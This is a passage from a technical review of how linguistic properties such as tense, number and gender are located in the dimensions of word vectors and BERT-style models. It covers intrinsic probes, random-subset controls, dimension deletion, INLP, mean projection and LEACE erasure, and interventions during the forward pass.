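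Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoided this with a probe based on the multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution. For each value *v* of a property, such as past tense, they estimated the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the vectors of words with that value. The covariance matrix records how much each dimension varies and how each pair of dimensions varies together. For any set of dimensions *C*, the probability of *v* is then

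p(v | h_C) = p(v) · N(h_C; μ_v,C, Σ_v,C) / Σ_u p(u) · N(h_C; μ_u,C, Σ_u,C)

Here p(v) is the share of words with value *v*, N is the Gaussian density, and the sum in the denominator covers every value *u* the property can take. The result is high when the word's numbers are typical of past-tense verbs and unusual for the other values.

The probe needs no retraining because any subset of its Gaussian variables is also Gaussian, with the same means and covariances. To evaluate dimensions 5, 40 and 544, the researcher keeps only those three entries of μ and the matching 3 × 3 block of Σ. A linear probe would need retraining. In the earlier toy example that mixed tense with sentence length, a linear probe needs a completely different cut-off when it uses only dimension 1, but the average value of dimension 1 in past-tense sentences stays the same.

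In all 36 languages, for both multilingual BERT and fastText, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues fitted the probe on one part of their annotated text, chose dimensions on a second and measured performance on a third. Their main measure was normalised mutual information, the share of the uncertainty about the property that the probe removes. If past and present tense are equally common, the uncertainty is one bit. A probe that always gives the correct tense 90 per cent probability leaves 0.15 bits, so it scores 0.85. They preferred this measure because accuracy can mislead when one value is common. In Latin, for example, their probe was right about 65 per cent of the time, but always guessing the most common value was about as accurate, and the mutual information was roughly zero.

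With the best two dimensions, fastText averaged 0.306 and BERT about half that. The gap narrowed to 0.053 with 50 dimensions. fastText's curve levelled off at about ten dimensions and BERT's at about 35, though 35 is an average and not every property needs that many. BERT's accuracy with 50 dimensions was about the same as with the full vector. BERT did better than fastText on animacy, gender and number with 50 dimensions, and in the Indic languages it was already ahead with two.

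The method depends on the values being roughly Gaussian, which they often aren't. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found two fastText dimensions that were informative about number in Portuguese but that their probe had passed over because the values weren't Gaussian enough. Adding poorly fitting dimensions can also lower the score, even though a larger set can't contain less information. The researchers corrected for this by plotting the best score from any smaller set tried so far, so their published curves can't go down.

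In *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) dropped the Gaussian assumption. They trained one linear probe while repeatedly setting random sets of dimensions to zero, so that its weights would work reasonably well for any subset. In one version, each dimension has its own probability of being kept. In the other, the training procedure draws the number of dimensions to keep, then draws a set of that size. Both versions learn which dimensions to keep more often.

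They compared these probes with the Gaussian probe on 29 combinations of language and property in six languages. On random sets of ten BERT dimensions, the version with a fixed set size scored higher than the Gaussian probe half the time. On sets of 250, it scored higher 99 per cent of the time, with an average of 0.54 against the Gaussian probe's −61.7. Although the Gaussian probe was generally more accurate, it made many confident mistakes with large sets, and such mistakes can push the mutual information score far below zero.

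The new probe also predicted gender more easily in languages with two genders (Arabic and Portuguese) than in those with three in these data (Russian and Polish), where the information was spread over more dimensions. The 30 most informative dimensions for grammatical number overlapped significantly between Russian, Polish, Portuguese, English and Arabic. Two random sets of 30 would share only about one dimension, so the same BERT dimensions seem to help represent number in quite different languages.

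### Limiting directions

All these methods choose among the model's own coordinates. A rank-constrained probe limits the number of directions instead. It multiplies the vector h by a matrix Π with *d* rows, which gives *d* weighted sums, and predicts the property from those sums alone:

h → Πh → prediction

Training adjusts Π and the rest of the probe together. Even a probe with *d* = 1 may still read all 768 coordinates.

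Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, used this method on BERT and on ELMo, an older model with 1,024 dimensions. They predicted each word's part of speech from 45 tags, which distinguish singular from plural nouns, for example. They also predicted the grammatical relation between pairs of words, again from 45 labels. For each task, they looked for the smallest *d* whose accuracy was within five percentage points of the best. In a control task, each word had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by recognising individual words. The table gives the accuracy and the number of directions for BERT.

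| BERT layer | Part of speech | Grammatical relation | Random tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84%, 5 directions | 88%, 6 directions | 80%, 128 directions |
| 4 | 88%, 6 directions | 90%, 5 directions | 80%, 128 directions |
| 8 | 88%, 7 directions | 90%, 5 directions | 75%, 256 directions |
| 12 | 85%, 10 directions | 88%, 6 directions | 68%, 256 directions |

Predicting the random tags took far more directions, so BERT's vectors aren't low-dimensional in general. A harder task, finding which word another word depends on, took 13 to 20 directions in these layers. The control for this task took about as few directions, perhaps because it had only three possible labels and was too easy.

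Five or six directions can distinguish 45 tags partly because Hernandez and Andreas put a small neural network after the projection, which can separate clusters that a single weighted sum can't. In principle, even one direction could be enough if each tag occupied its own band of values along it. Linear probes given as many directions did somewhat worse, so the small number of directions needed partly reflects the probe's flexibility.

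Hernandez and Andreas then tested whether these few directions depended on few coordinates. They took a probe with ten directions and removed BERT's coordinates one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal did the least damage. The probe needed more than half of the 768 coordinates to stay within five points of the best accuracy. That is far more than the 35 found by Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, but the two results are compatible because the 45 tags combine several properties and Hernandez and Andreas didn't retrain the probe as they removed coordinates. It had been trained with all 768 available, and nothing in that training required it to rely on only a few. As they point out, a smaller set may exist.

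They also checked whether BERT uses the directions. They found four directions that distinguish kinds of noun and three that distinguish kinds of verb. They hid a word in sentences such as "The author that the senators hurt is okay", removed one set of directions from the hidden word's final-layer vector, and let BERT predict the word. Without the noun directions, BERT became worse at choosing between "author" and "authors" but was about as good as before at choosing between "is" and "are". Without the verb directions, the opposite happened.

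The damage was also narrow. Removing the noun directions lowered the total probability of nouns in the subject position only from 0.85 to 0.82, so BERT still predicted a noun, but its choice of form was less certain. This is fairly strong evidence that BERT's output layer uses these few directions, though the test covered only agreement and the last layer.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is another way to limit the number of directions a probe sees. It finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. A researcher can keep the top ten and train an ordinary probe on them. PCA doesn't use the labels, so it can discard the directions that encode the property. If sentence length shifts the vectors along one direction with a standard deviation of 10, and tense shifts them by only 1 along another, the first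 component will capture length and miss tense.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* shows that variation in a model's vectors can be a misleading guide to a property. It trained probes on the full vectors of 25 models in six languages. In English, linear probes identified a word's inflection, such as past tense or plural, with 90 to 98 per cent accuracy at every depth. Accuracy for the word's dictionary form started between 83 and 98 per cent and fell to between 31 and 79 per cent by the last layer. In the middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a single principal component accounted for over 90 per cent of the variation, while the middle layer of the standard small BERT needed 451 components to reach that share.

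The study traces Qwen's low count to a few dimensions with very large values, reaching about 8,000, which account for most of the variation regardless of what they represent. The low count therefore doesn't show that Qwen stores inflection in one direction. Inflection was about equally easy to predict in both layers, at 96 per cent in Qwen and 98 per cent in BERT.

### Comparing with random subsets

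An accuracy curve can level off early, as if the property were concentrated in a few dimensions, even when it is spread evenly across all of them. If the signal in the earlier example, shared equally by 768 axes, is made four times as strong, the class means lie at ±8 along the best direction. One axis then gives 61 per cent accuracy, ten give 82 per cent, 33 give 95 per cent and 50 give 98 per cent. Any 33 axes would do equally well, yet a researcher who selected 33 might report that the property sits in 4 per cent of the representation.

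The remedy is to draw many random sets of dimensions of the same size, train a new probe on each, and compare their accuracy with that of the selected set. If the selected dimensions do much better, they hold more information about the property than a typical set of that size. If the accuracies are close, the property is widely spread, even if the selected set's accuracy is high.

As a control, Wang and colleagues trained probes on random sets of dimensions, averaging the results of 30 sets for each number of dimensions chosen by LASSO. The probes on random sets also detected ungrammatical sentences clearly better than chance. Probes on the selected dimensions did better still, and their advantage grew as the sets became smaller. Wang and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread across most layers but that a small group of dimensions has a disproportionate share of it. Without the control,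 the finding that about ten dimensions work well would have seemed much stronger evidence that the signal is concentrated.

Stańczak and colleagues provide figures for random sets of BERT dimensions, from probes they retrained for every set. On average across six combinations of language and property, normalised mutual information was:

| Random dimensions | 10 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | All 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
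| Score | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Fifty randomly chosen dimensions therefore provide over 40 per cent of the information that the probe can get from the whole vector. Choosing the dimensions carefully still makes a difference. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues got about 0.15 from BERT's best two dimensions, more than ten random ones provide here, although the two studies averaged over different languages and used different probes.

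Karwa and Singh did not test random sets of dimensions, but one of their checks comes close. For each property, they trained probes on the 25 top-ranked dimensions of every other property. For tense in BERT, the best of these sets came from the control, whose ranking was based on unrelated sentences and so should not favour tense. A probe trained on this set was 91.5 per cent accurate, though the set's ten highest-ranked dimensions include none of the top ten for tense. The dimensions ranked for tense are better, since a probe reached about 95 per cent with 11 of them. But 25 more or less arbitrary dimensions also contain most of the information a probe needs to tell past from present in these sentences.

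A random-subset control doesn't correct for the luck involved in picking the best of many dimensions. Correcting for that luck requires test data that wasn't used in the search. The control also doesn't show whether a smaller set would have been enough, and greedy selection can miss one. In the toy example with sentence length, two dimensions together predict tense perfectly, but each is nearly useless alone. If a third dimension is 60 per cent accurate by itself, greedy selection picks it first and may add several others before it finds the pair. The number of dimensions at which a curve levels off is therefore an upper limit on how many the probe needs.

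Nor does the curve test exclusivity, since it would look the same if the dimensions left out held several more copies of the property.

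## Removing dimensions and probing again

To test whether a dimension is the only one that encodes a property, a researcher removes it from the stored vectors and trains a new probe on the remaining dimensions. The language model isn't run again, so the result shows what information the vectors contain but not whether the model uses it.

### Ways of removing a dimension

The researcher can delete the dimension, which leaves BERT's vectors with 767 numbers, or overwrite it in every vector with zero, its average value or random noise. The choice hardly affects a new probe trained on the altered vectors, but it can greatly change the accuracy of an old probe trained on the intact ones.

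Suppose one dimension averages 11 in past-tense sentences and 9 in present-tense ones, and a second averages +1 and −1. Both have independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the tenses are equally common. A cut-off on either dimension classifies 84.1 per cent of sentences correctly. A probe that adds the two numbers, subtracts 10 and predicts "past" for any positive result reaches 92.1 per cent. Removing the first dimension then has these effects:

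| Replacement for the first dimension | Accuracy of the old probe | Accuracy of a new probe |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 50% | 84.1% |
| Its average, 10 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Its value in a randomly chosen sentence | 71.1% | 84.1% |
| Nothing (deletion) | Cannot run | 84.1% |

Replacing the removed dimension with zeros makes all the old probe's scores about 10 too low, so it predicts "present" for every sentence. Replacing it with its average favors neither answer, so the prediction depends on the second dimension. Random values sometimes outweigh the second dimension and cause extra errors. A newly trained probe avoids these problems because its bias can compensate for a constant and, with enough training sentences, it learns to give noise almost no weight.

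Klubička and Kelleher prefer noise to deletion because a probe has fewer chances to fit an accidental pattern in the data when the vector is shorter. This matters little when a researcher removes one of 768 dimensions, but more when they remove hundreds.

### Why removing an informative dimension may cost little

In this example, a probe on the first dimension alone classifies 84.1 per cent of sentences correctly, yet removing that dimension lowers accuracy by only eight points, from 92.1 to 84.1 per cent. If the second dimension were an exact copy of the first, noise included, removing either one would not lower accuracy. The loss also shrinks as more dimensions carry the signal. In the earlier example with nine dimensions, removing one lowered accuracy by about a point.

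A small loss therefore shows that a dimension isn't exclusive, but the dimension could still be sufficient, or nearly so. If dimensions are ranked by how much accuracy falls without them, those at the bottom may still hold a lot of information.

Redundancy is also the main reason to train a new probe after removing dimensions. If two dimensions are exact copies and a LASSO probe has kept only one, overwriting that one lowers the probe's accuracy to chance, while overwriting the other has no effect. The old probe's drop in accuracy shows only which dimensions it relied on.

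### Removing a direction

A researcher can also remove a direction by projecting it out. If *w* is a vector of length 1 along the direction, each representation *h* becomes

h′ = h − (h · w)w

The product *h* · *w* measures how far *h* extends along *w*, and the formula subtracts that much of *w*. For example, projecting the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) out of the vector (3, 1) gives (1, −1), which has no extent along the diagonal. If *w* lies along the axis of dimension 544, the formula sets that dimension to zero.

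An obvious candidate for *w* is the direction of a linear probe's weights. The old probe then becomes useless, because every vector gets the same score, but a new probe may find the property along another direction. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, dealt with this by repeating the process, a method they called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
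2. Project the probe's direction out of every vector.
3. Train a new probe on the changed vectors and project out its direction too.
4. Continue until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common value.

They tested INLP on GloVe, which, like fastText, gives each word one fixed vector. At first, a linear probe could perfectly separate thousands of words by whether they had male or female associations. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3 per cent. A small neural network trained on the same vectors still reached 85 per cent, so INLP had removed only the information that a linear probe can use.

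The choice of directions also made a large difference. Linear accuracy was 54.4 per cent after ten rounds of INLP, but 80.7 per cent after removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between the vectors for "woman" and "man". Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions in these vectors.

However, the number of rounds INLP needs is a poor measure of how many directions a property occupies. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, repeated the experiment with a different direction, the difference between the average vectors of the two groups. Projecting out this one direction, a method they call mean projection, was as effective as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP. A non-linear probe was also slightly less accurate after mean projection than after INLP, at 81.6 per cent.

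They attribute the difference to the probe in INLP, a support vector machine trained to maximize the gap between the two groups. Its direction depends mostly on the words nearest the boundary. If most words lie farther away, removing that direction can leave most of the two groups well separated. The averages use every word, although a few extreme vectors can distort them.

### Why one direction is enough

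In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why a single direction can be enough. A linear probe can't achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess if, and only if, the average vectors of the classes are identical. Loss is the penalty that training reduces, and the theorem applies to any convex (bowl-shaped) loss, such as that of logistic regression.

If past and present sentences have the same average vector, any weighted sum of the dimensions has the same average score in both classes. With a convex loss, replacing every score with that average never increases the average loss. The probe would therefore do at least as well by giving every sentence the same score.

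Now suppose the averages differ. We can start from the best constant guess and give the probe a very small weight along the direction from the present average to the past one. On average, this raises the scores of past sentences relative to present ones, which lowers the loss, so the probe has found some information about tense.

Removing one direction is therefore always enough to hide a two-valued property from linear probes. Projecting out the difference between the class averages makes the averages identical, whether that difference lies along one dimension or is spread over all 768. A property with *n* values needs at most *n* − 1 directions.

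The theorem also implies that, for linear probes, a dimension is exclusive exactly when it is the only one on which the class averages differ. In a real model, the averages are unlikely to match on all the other 767 dimensions, so exclusivity is a matter of degree.

Projecting out the difference in averages can remove other information too. LEACE, which stands for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages identical while changing the vectors as little as possible, measured by the average squared change. It has three steps:

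1. Rescale and rotate the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction and no two dimensions correlate. This is called whitening.
2. In the whitened space, project out the difference between the class averages.
3. Undo the whitening.

For a two-valued property, these steps combine into one formula. Let μ be the average of all vectors, Σ their covariance matrix and δ the difference between the class averages:

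h′ = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

The fraction estimates how much of the property a vector contains, using the weights Σ⁻¹δ, which account for how the dimensions vary together. The formula then subtracts that amount along δ. Because LEACE measures the property along one direction and subtracts it along another, the projection is usually oblique rather than perpendicular.

The earlier toy model, in which dimension 1 mixes tense with sentence length and dimension 2 holds length alone, shows how the methods differ. If tense and length are independent, the methods produce these vectors for sentences of 11 words:

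| Method | Past | Present |
|---|---|---|
| None | (12, 11) | (10, 11) |
| INLP, one round | (11.5, 11.5) | (10.5, 10.5) |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Mean projection | (0, 11) | (0, 11) |
| LEACE | (11, 11) | (11, 11) |

The first INLP probe predicts tense from dimension 1 minus dimension 2. Projecting out the probe's direction leaves a small difference between the tenses, so INLP runs a second round, which also removes sentence length. Mean projection removes tense in one step and keeps length in dimension 2. LEACE removes only tense and keeps length in both dimensions.

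### What a collapse in accuracy can show

If a researcher chooses a direction from the class averages and removes it, accuracy would fall to chance for any two-valued property. The drop therefore does not show that the model has a special one-dimensional code for the property. The next table uses the earlier example, in which the full probe is 97.7 per cent accurate and the signal is spread evenly over some number of axes.

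| Axes sharing the signal | New probe after deleting one of those axes | New probe after removing the difference in averages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 92.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 97.1% | 50% |
| 768 | 97.7% | 50% |

The last column is the same whether a property lies on a single dimension or is spread over the whole vector, so we can't use it to tell the two cases apart. We can tell them apart by deleting a native dimension, because the researcher can't adjust its direction to suit the property. An intermediate result would also depend on the direction removed. In this example, removing a direction at 45 degrees to the difference in averages would leave a new probe with 92.1 per cent accuracy, however many axes shared the signal.

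It would be more informative if a direction computed from one kind of sentence also erased the property from other kinds. The theorem does not guarantee this, because it applies only to the vectors used to compute the averages. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out that a linear probe trained on those same vectors must have an AUC of exactly 0.5 after LEACE, so this result provides no evidence about new data.

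Even on the original vectors, some information can survive. Suppose a dimension takes the values −1, −1 and 2 in three past-tense sentences and 1, 1 and −2 in three present-tense ones. Both averages are zero, so logistic regression gives the dimension no weight. Yet a cut-off at zero that labels negative values as past tense is right for four of the six sentences. A researcher who searches for the best cut-off on each dimension could therefore find a signal that LEACE had supposedly erased.

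Information can also remain within subgroups. If a dimension is high in past-tense questions but low in past-tense statements, the overall averages for the two tenses may match even though tense is easy to predict within each sentence type. A study by He and colleagues found such information in image representations. After they used LEACE to erase one attribute of photographed faces, such as a physical trait, probes could still detect it among photographs that shared a second attribute.

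Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, compared the three methods on BERT by training new linear probes after applying each one. The probes predicted a word's grammatical relation or its part of speech, with either a fine or a broad set of part-of-speech tags.

| Property | Values | Most common value | Before removal | After INLP | After mean projection | After LEACE |
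|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 41 | 11.4% | 76.8% | 9.7% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 45 | 13.2% | 90.0% | 10.8% | 16.7% | 16.3% |
| Broad part of speech | 12 | 31.8% | 92.4% | 33.9% | 24.1% | 25.9% |

All three methods brought accuracy close to, or below, that of always guessing the most common value. But for grammatical relations, INLP used 779 projections, more than the number of dimensions in BERT's vectors, while the other two methods used 41. INLP also changed the vectors much more overall. The number of INLP projections is therefore weak evidence of how widely BERT spreads a property, and the low accuracy after INLP is partly due to general damage to the vectors.

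### Information in the length of the vector

Some information doesn't belong to any dimension or direction. The norm of a vector is its length in space, which depends on all its coordinates:

‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + h₇₆₈²)

A vector's norm is a single number, like its value on one dimension, but a linear probe can't calculate it because it isn't a weighted sum of the vector's values. The norm can also still distinguish classes after linear erasure. For example, if past-tense vectors are long, present-tense vectors are short, and both are spread evenly over all directions, the class averages are identical but the norm still separates the tenses.

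Klubička and Kelleher designed their noise method to separate the information in a vector's norm from the information in its dimensions. To remove the information in the dimensions, they replaced each vector with random numbers rescaled to the original norm. To remove the information in the norm, they kept each vector's direction but gave it a random length. They used the tasks of Conneau and colleagues and represented each sentence by the average of its word vectors. In each condition, they trained a small neural network 50 times and averaged the AUCs.

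| Task | Model | Intact vectors | Norm randomised | Only the norm kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | GloVe | 0.948 | 0.938 | 0.548 |
| Sentence length | BERT | 0.973 | 0.973 | 0.505 |
| Swapped words | GloVe | 0.502 | 0.503 | 0.499 |
| Swapped words | BERT | 0.938 | 0.937 | 0.556 |
| Semantic odd man out | BERT | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.527 |
| Tense | BERT | 0.914 | 0.912 | 0.501 |

The norm carries some information about sentence length in GloVe and about swapped or replaced words in BERT, but apparently none about tense. It isn't the only source of information for any of these tasks, since randomising it barely lowered the scores.

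In GloVe, the norm is linked to sentence length because averaging many vectors that point in different directions cancels out much of their length, an explanation Klubička and Kelleher credit to earlier work. If the word vectors were independent and centred on zero, the average of 20 would typically be half as long as the average of five. BERT's values aren't centred on zero, and its norm correlates only weakly with sentence length. BERT's norm correlates more strongly with swapped words, at −0.32, so sentences with swapped words tend to have shorter vectors.

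The scores in the last column probably understate how informative the norm is, because the probe had to infer it from 300 or 768 random numbers. If BERT's norms are roughly normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, a correlation of −0.32 implies an AUC of about 0.69 for swapped words from the norm alone, well above the probe's 0.556.

The norm had a larger role in a later experiment. In *Probing Taxonomic and Thematic Embeddings for Taxonomic Information*, Klubička and Kelleher (2023) trained a probe to tell from the vectors of two words, such as "north" and "direction", which word was more general. One set of GloVe vectors came from artificial text generated by random walks through WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. With these vectors, the probe's AUC was 0.882, and the norms alone gave 0.662. Randomising the norms lowered the score to 0.844,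 while deleting half of each vector's dimensions lowered it only to 0.873. A search for a single dimension would have missed the information in the norm.

### Deleting half the vector

Deleting half of a vector tests many dimensions at once to see whether any is the only one that carries a property. If each half predicts the property about as well as the whole vector, no dimension is the only one that carries it, because each dimension is missing from one of the halves.

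Klubička and Kelleher ran this test on four sets of 300-dimensional word vectors, training new probes on the shortened vectors. For GloVe vectors from ordinary web text, removing the first half of each vector lowered the AUC from 0.933 to 0.912, and removing the second half instead lowered it to 0.918. In the other three sets, the AUC fell by between 0.01 and 0.03. They took this as a sign that the vectors are redundant, with each half carrying more than half of the information the task needs.

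The losses look larger when compared with another of their baselines. A probe given only one of the two words still scored 0.852, probably because some words are usually the general term in a pair and others the specific one. Adding the second word raises the score by only 0.08, and deleting half of each vector loses about a fifth to a quarter of that gain. Even so, no single dimension is essential to the task.

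Klubička, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2023) ran a similar test on idioms in *Idioms, Probing and Dangerous Things*. They trained probes to tell whether phrases such as "hit the road" were literal or idiomatic, and tested them on phrases that weren't in the training data. With BERT, deleting the second half of the sentence vector lowered the AUC from 0.841 to 0.814, but deleting the first half raised it to 0.867.

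Deleting dimensions can't add information about idioms, so the higher score must come from the probe using the remaining ones better. This is plausible because a probe with 768 inputs can easily fit accidental patterns in only 1,205 sentences. When the researchers repeatedly drew new sets of test phrases, the gain shrank to 0.005. In their discussion, they place the idiom information in the first half of the vector, but these scores suggest it is in the second.

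Klubička and colleagues doubt that we can learn much about idioms in general from the result. The dataset contains labelling errors, has more idiomatic than literal examples and doesn't control for sentence length. The experiment does show that a change in score after deletion can reflect how easily a probe learns from a small dataset, as well as what information the deleted dimensions held.

### Deleting dimensions at random

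Takeshita et al. (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, tested random deletion on a larger scale, with six models that turn a text into a single vector. The 26 tasks included finding relevant documents and classifying texts. They deleted dimensions instead of setting them to zero, because zero is close to the normal values of some dimensions and far from those of others.

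The models kept between 95 and 98 per cent of their original classification scores after the researchers removed a random half of the dimensions. On document search, five models kept at least 94 per cent and the sixth kept 87 per cent. The results varied little between ten random draws. The effect was less consistent in language models that generate text. When the researchers halved the final vectors inside these models, accuracy on one set of maths problems fell from 76 to about 1 per cent.

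These tasks draw on many properties of a text. A single dimension devoted to tense could be removed without much effect on document search, so the results don't rule out exclusive dimensions for particular properties. They also support comparing any selected set of dimensions with random ones.

Having many dimensions that are near-copies of one another does not seem to explain this result. Takeshita and colleagues trained two models further, which made their dimensions less correlated. If near-copies were the cause, the shortened vectors should have performed progressively worse relative to the full ones, but their relative performance stayed about the same.

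However, a signal can survive random deletion even when no axes are near-copies of each other. In the earlier example, 768 axes share the tense signal evenly, and the correlation between any two of them is only about 0.005. Each axis adds a little independent evidence, so a random half of them would still classify 92.1 per cent of sentences correctly, compared with 97.7 per cent for all 768.

Takeshita and colleagues instead suggest that random deletion does little harm because it removes harmful dimensions along with useful ones. When they removed dimensions one at a time, many of the removals improved the average score. In the E5-large model, this was true of 430 of the 1,024 dimensions on the classification tasks.

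But most of these improvements were tiny. E5-large's average score was about 0.714, and removing a dimension typically changed only the fourth decimal place. If most dimensions made no real difference to the tasks, about half of the removals would look beneficial by chance. Removing many of the supposedly harmful dimensions together improved some models' search scores, but a convincing test would require choosing the dimensions on one set of tasks and measuring the effect on another.

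## Ablation inside the running model

Tests on stored vectors can't show whether the model uses a dimension. For that, a researcher has to change the dimension during the forward pass, the model's run from input text to prediction. For grammatical number in BERT, the test goes like this:

1. Take a sentence such as "The boy with the keys locks the door", hide the verb, and run the sentence through the first few layers.
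2. Change the dimension in the vectors of one or more tokens.
3. Run the remaining layers on the changed vectors.
4. Check whether the model still gives "locks" a higher probability than "lock".

If ablating a dimension changes the model's prediction, the later layers depend on that dimension in some way. Like a probe that isn't retrained after the ablation, these layers can't adjust to the change, so the result depends on the value used to replace the original.

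### Removing a value or reversing it

A researcher can remove a dimension's value or set it to the opposite one, such as singular instead of plural. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, covered both with one formula. If λ measures how far a vector h extends along a direction b of length 1, the changed vector is

h′ = h − αλb

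Setting α = 1 removes the vector's component along b, and setting α = 2 reverses it. If b is the axis of one dimension, these settings turn a value of 3 into 0 and −3, respectively. The formula assumes that the two classes lie on opposite sides of zero. If a dimension averages 11 for plural and 9 for singular, the researcher would have to reflect values around 10 instead.

Removal and reversal can give different results when the model has more than one copy of a property. Suppose two dimensions both hold +1 for plural and −1 for singular, and the later layers add them up and predict a plural verb if the sum is positive. In a plural sentence, changing the first dimension has these effects:

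| α | First dimension | Sum | Predicted verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | 1 | 2 | Plural |
| 1 (removal) | 0 | 1 | Plural |
| 2 (reversal) | −1 | 0 | Undecided |
| 3 (stronger reversal) | −2 | −1 | Singular |

Removing the first dimension leaves the prediction unchanged, even though the model uses that dimension. Strongly reversing it reveals the dependence, but could also let a minor copy of the information override a major one. The reversal shows that a dimension can control the output, but not that it is normally the main influence on it.

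After a perfect removal, the model has to guess between two verb forms and gets about half of them right. A badly damaged model would also get about half right, so a fall to that level could mean either. A successful reversal takes accuracy towards zero, which general damage is unlikely to do because it would have to make the model consistently wrong.

### Good for a probe or used by the model

Antverg and Belinkov tested whether the dimensions that work best for a probe are also the ones the model uses. They studied multilingual BERT in nine languages: Arabic, Bulgarian, English, Finnish, French, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Turkish. Their 13 properties were animacy, aspect, case, definiteness, gender, mood, number, part of speech, person, polarity, possession, tense and voice. With three layers (2, 7 and 12), the available data gave 156 combinations of language, property and layer. For each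 one, they ranked the 768 dimensions in three ways:

- *Linear* trains a linear probe on all dimensions and ranks them by the size of their weights.
- *Gaussian* is the greedy selection method of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues.
- *Probeless* uses no probe. It averages the vectors for each value of the property and ranks the dimensions by how much these averages differ.

The first pitfall they describe is judging a ranking with the same probe that produced it, because a good probe can make a poor ranking look good. To separate the quality of the ranking from that of the probe, they tested every ranking with both the linear and the Gaussian probe, along with reversed rankings and a random one. In almost half of the combinations, the proper rankings beat the random one and the random one beat the reversed ones, as expected. In the rest, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice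 of dimensions. For example, for part of speech in Hindi, the Gaussian probe did better with badly chosen dimensions than the linear probe did with the dimensions it ranked highest. For animacy in Russian, the linear probe had the same advantage over the Gaussian one.

Antverg and Belinkov attribute the Gaussian probe's successes partly to memorising which words have which label, and its failures to dimensions whose values aren't Gaussian. Its ranking of dimensions was still the best for choosing small sets. Even the linear probe was more accurate with a few dimensions from the Gaussian ranking than with the same number from its own.

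The second pitfall is assuming that the model uses any information a probe can extract. Antverg and Belinkov changed the top-ranked dimensions during the forward pass on English, Spanish and French text, and counted how often the model predicted the right word in the wrong form, such as "made" for "makes".

Setting dimensions to zero hardly worked. The researchers could zero about 400 dimensions in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, before the model made more errors. At first it mostly produced common words such as "and" by mistake, and after 600 to 700 dimensions were zeroed, it mostly produced punctuation. In some cases, zeroing the lowest-ranked dimensions first gave better results than zeroing the highest-ranked ones first. The model probably withstood the changes partly because the researchers didn't hide any words, so it only had to repeat its input.

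They had more success when they moved dimensions towards the average for a different value of the property:

new value = old value + α × (average for the new property value − average for the old one)

α was 8 for the top-ranked dimension and decreased to 0 for the lowest-ranked. For Spanish gender in layer 2, moving the top 50 Probeless dimensions made 49 per cent of the predictions wrong, and 37 per cent of all predictions were the right word in the wrong gender. Zeroing the same 50 dimensions made only 1 per cent of the predictions wrong, and none had the wrong gender.

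The next table gives results for the final layer. Each cell contains the share of predictions that were the right word in the wrong form, and the number of dimensions moved by the time this share levelled off.

| Property | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English number | 11%, 130 | 4%, 60 | 17%, 110 |
| English tense | 51%, 60 | 41%, 120 | 46%, 30 |
| Spanish number | 23%, 150 | 16%, 140 | 40%, 80 |
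| Spanish tense | 31%, 130 | 18%, 70 | 33%, 60 |
| Spanish gender | 26%, 130 | 16%, 110 | 35%, 60 |
| French number | 7%, 110 | 11%, 150 | 33%, 120 |
| French tense | 14%, 150 | 7%, 110 | 15%, 90 |
| French gender | 14%, 170 | 6%, 140 | 20%, 60 |

The Gaussian ranking, which was best for small probes, did worst in seven of the eight rows. Probeless, which usually did worse than the other two in probing, did best in seven. The gaps were smaller in layer 7. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, Linear did about as well as Probeless, and Gaussian again did worse.

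Part of Probeless's advantage may come from the test itself. Probeless selects the dimensions with the largest differences between averages, and the intervention moves each dimension in proportion to that difference, so the dimensions Probeless selects tend to move furthest. Probeless also caused the most errors of other kinds. Gaussian's poor results are better evidence that the dimensions most useful to a probe can differ from those the model uses, although the test may also have favored Linear, because it shares more dimensions with Probeless than Gaussian does.

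None of these results seems to show a single dimension controlling a word's form. In multilingual BERT, the effect levelled off only after at least 30 dimensions were altered, and smaller values of α changed fewer words. If one dimension determined a word's form, moving it by the ordinary difference between averages should be enough to change that form. BERT models trained on one language generally needed fewer dimensions and showed larger effects.

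### Where BERT uses grammatical number

A model can also use a property at some words and not at others. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, using Wikipedia sentences in which BERT had to choose the form of a hidden verb. Linear probes could read number from nouns almost perfectly in every layer. Number information was absent from the hidden verb's vector at first and nearly complete by the middle layers. The researchers then used INLP to remove number from either the subject noun or the hidden verb, one layer at a time.

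| Layer | Directions removed from the noun | Loss of accuracy | Directions removed from the hidden verb | Loss of accuracy |
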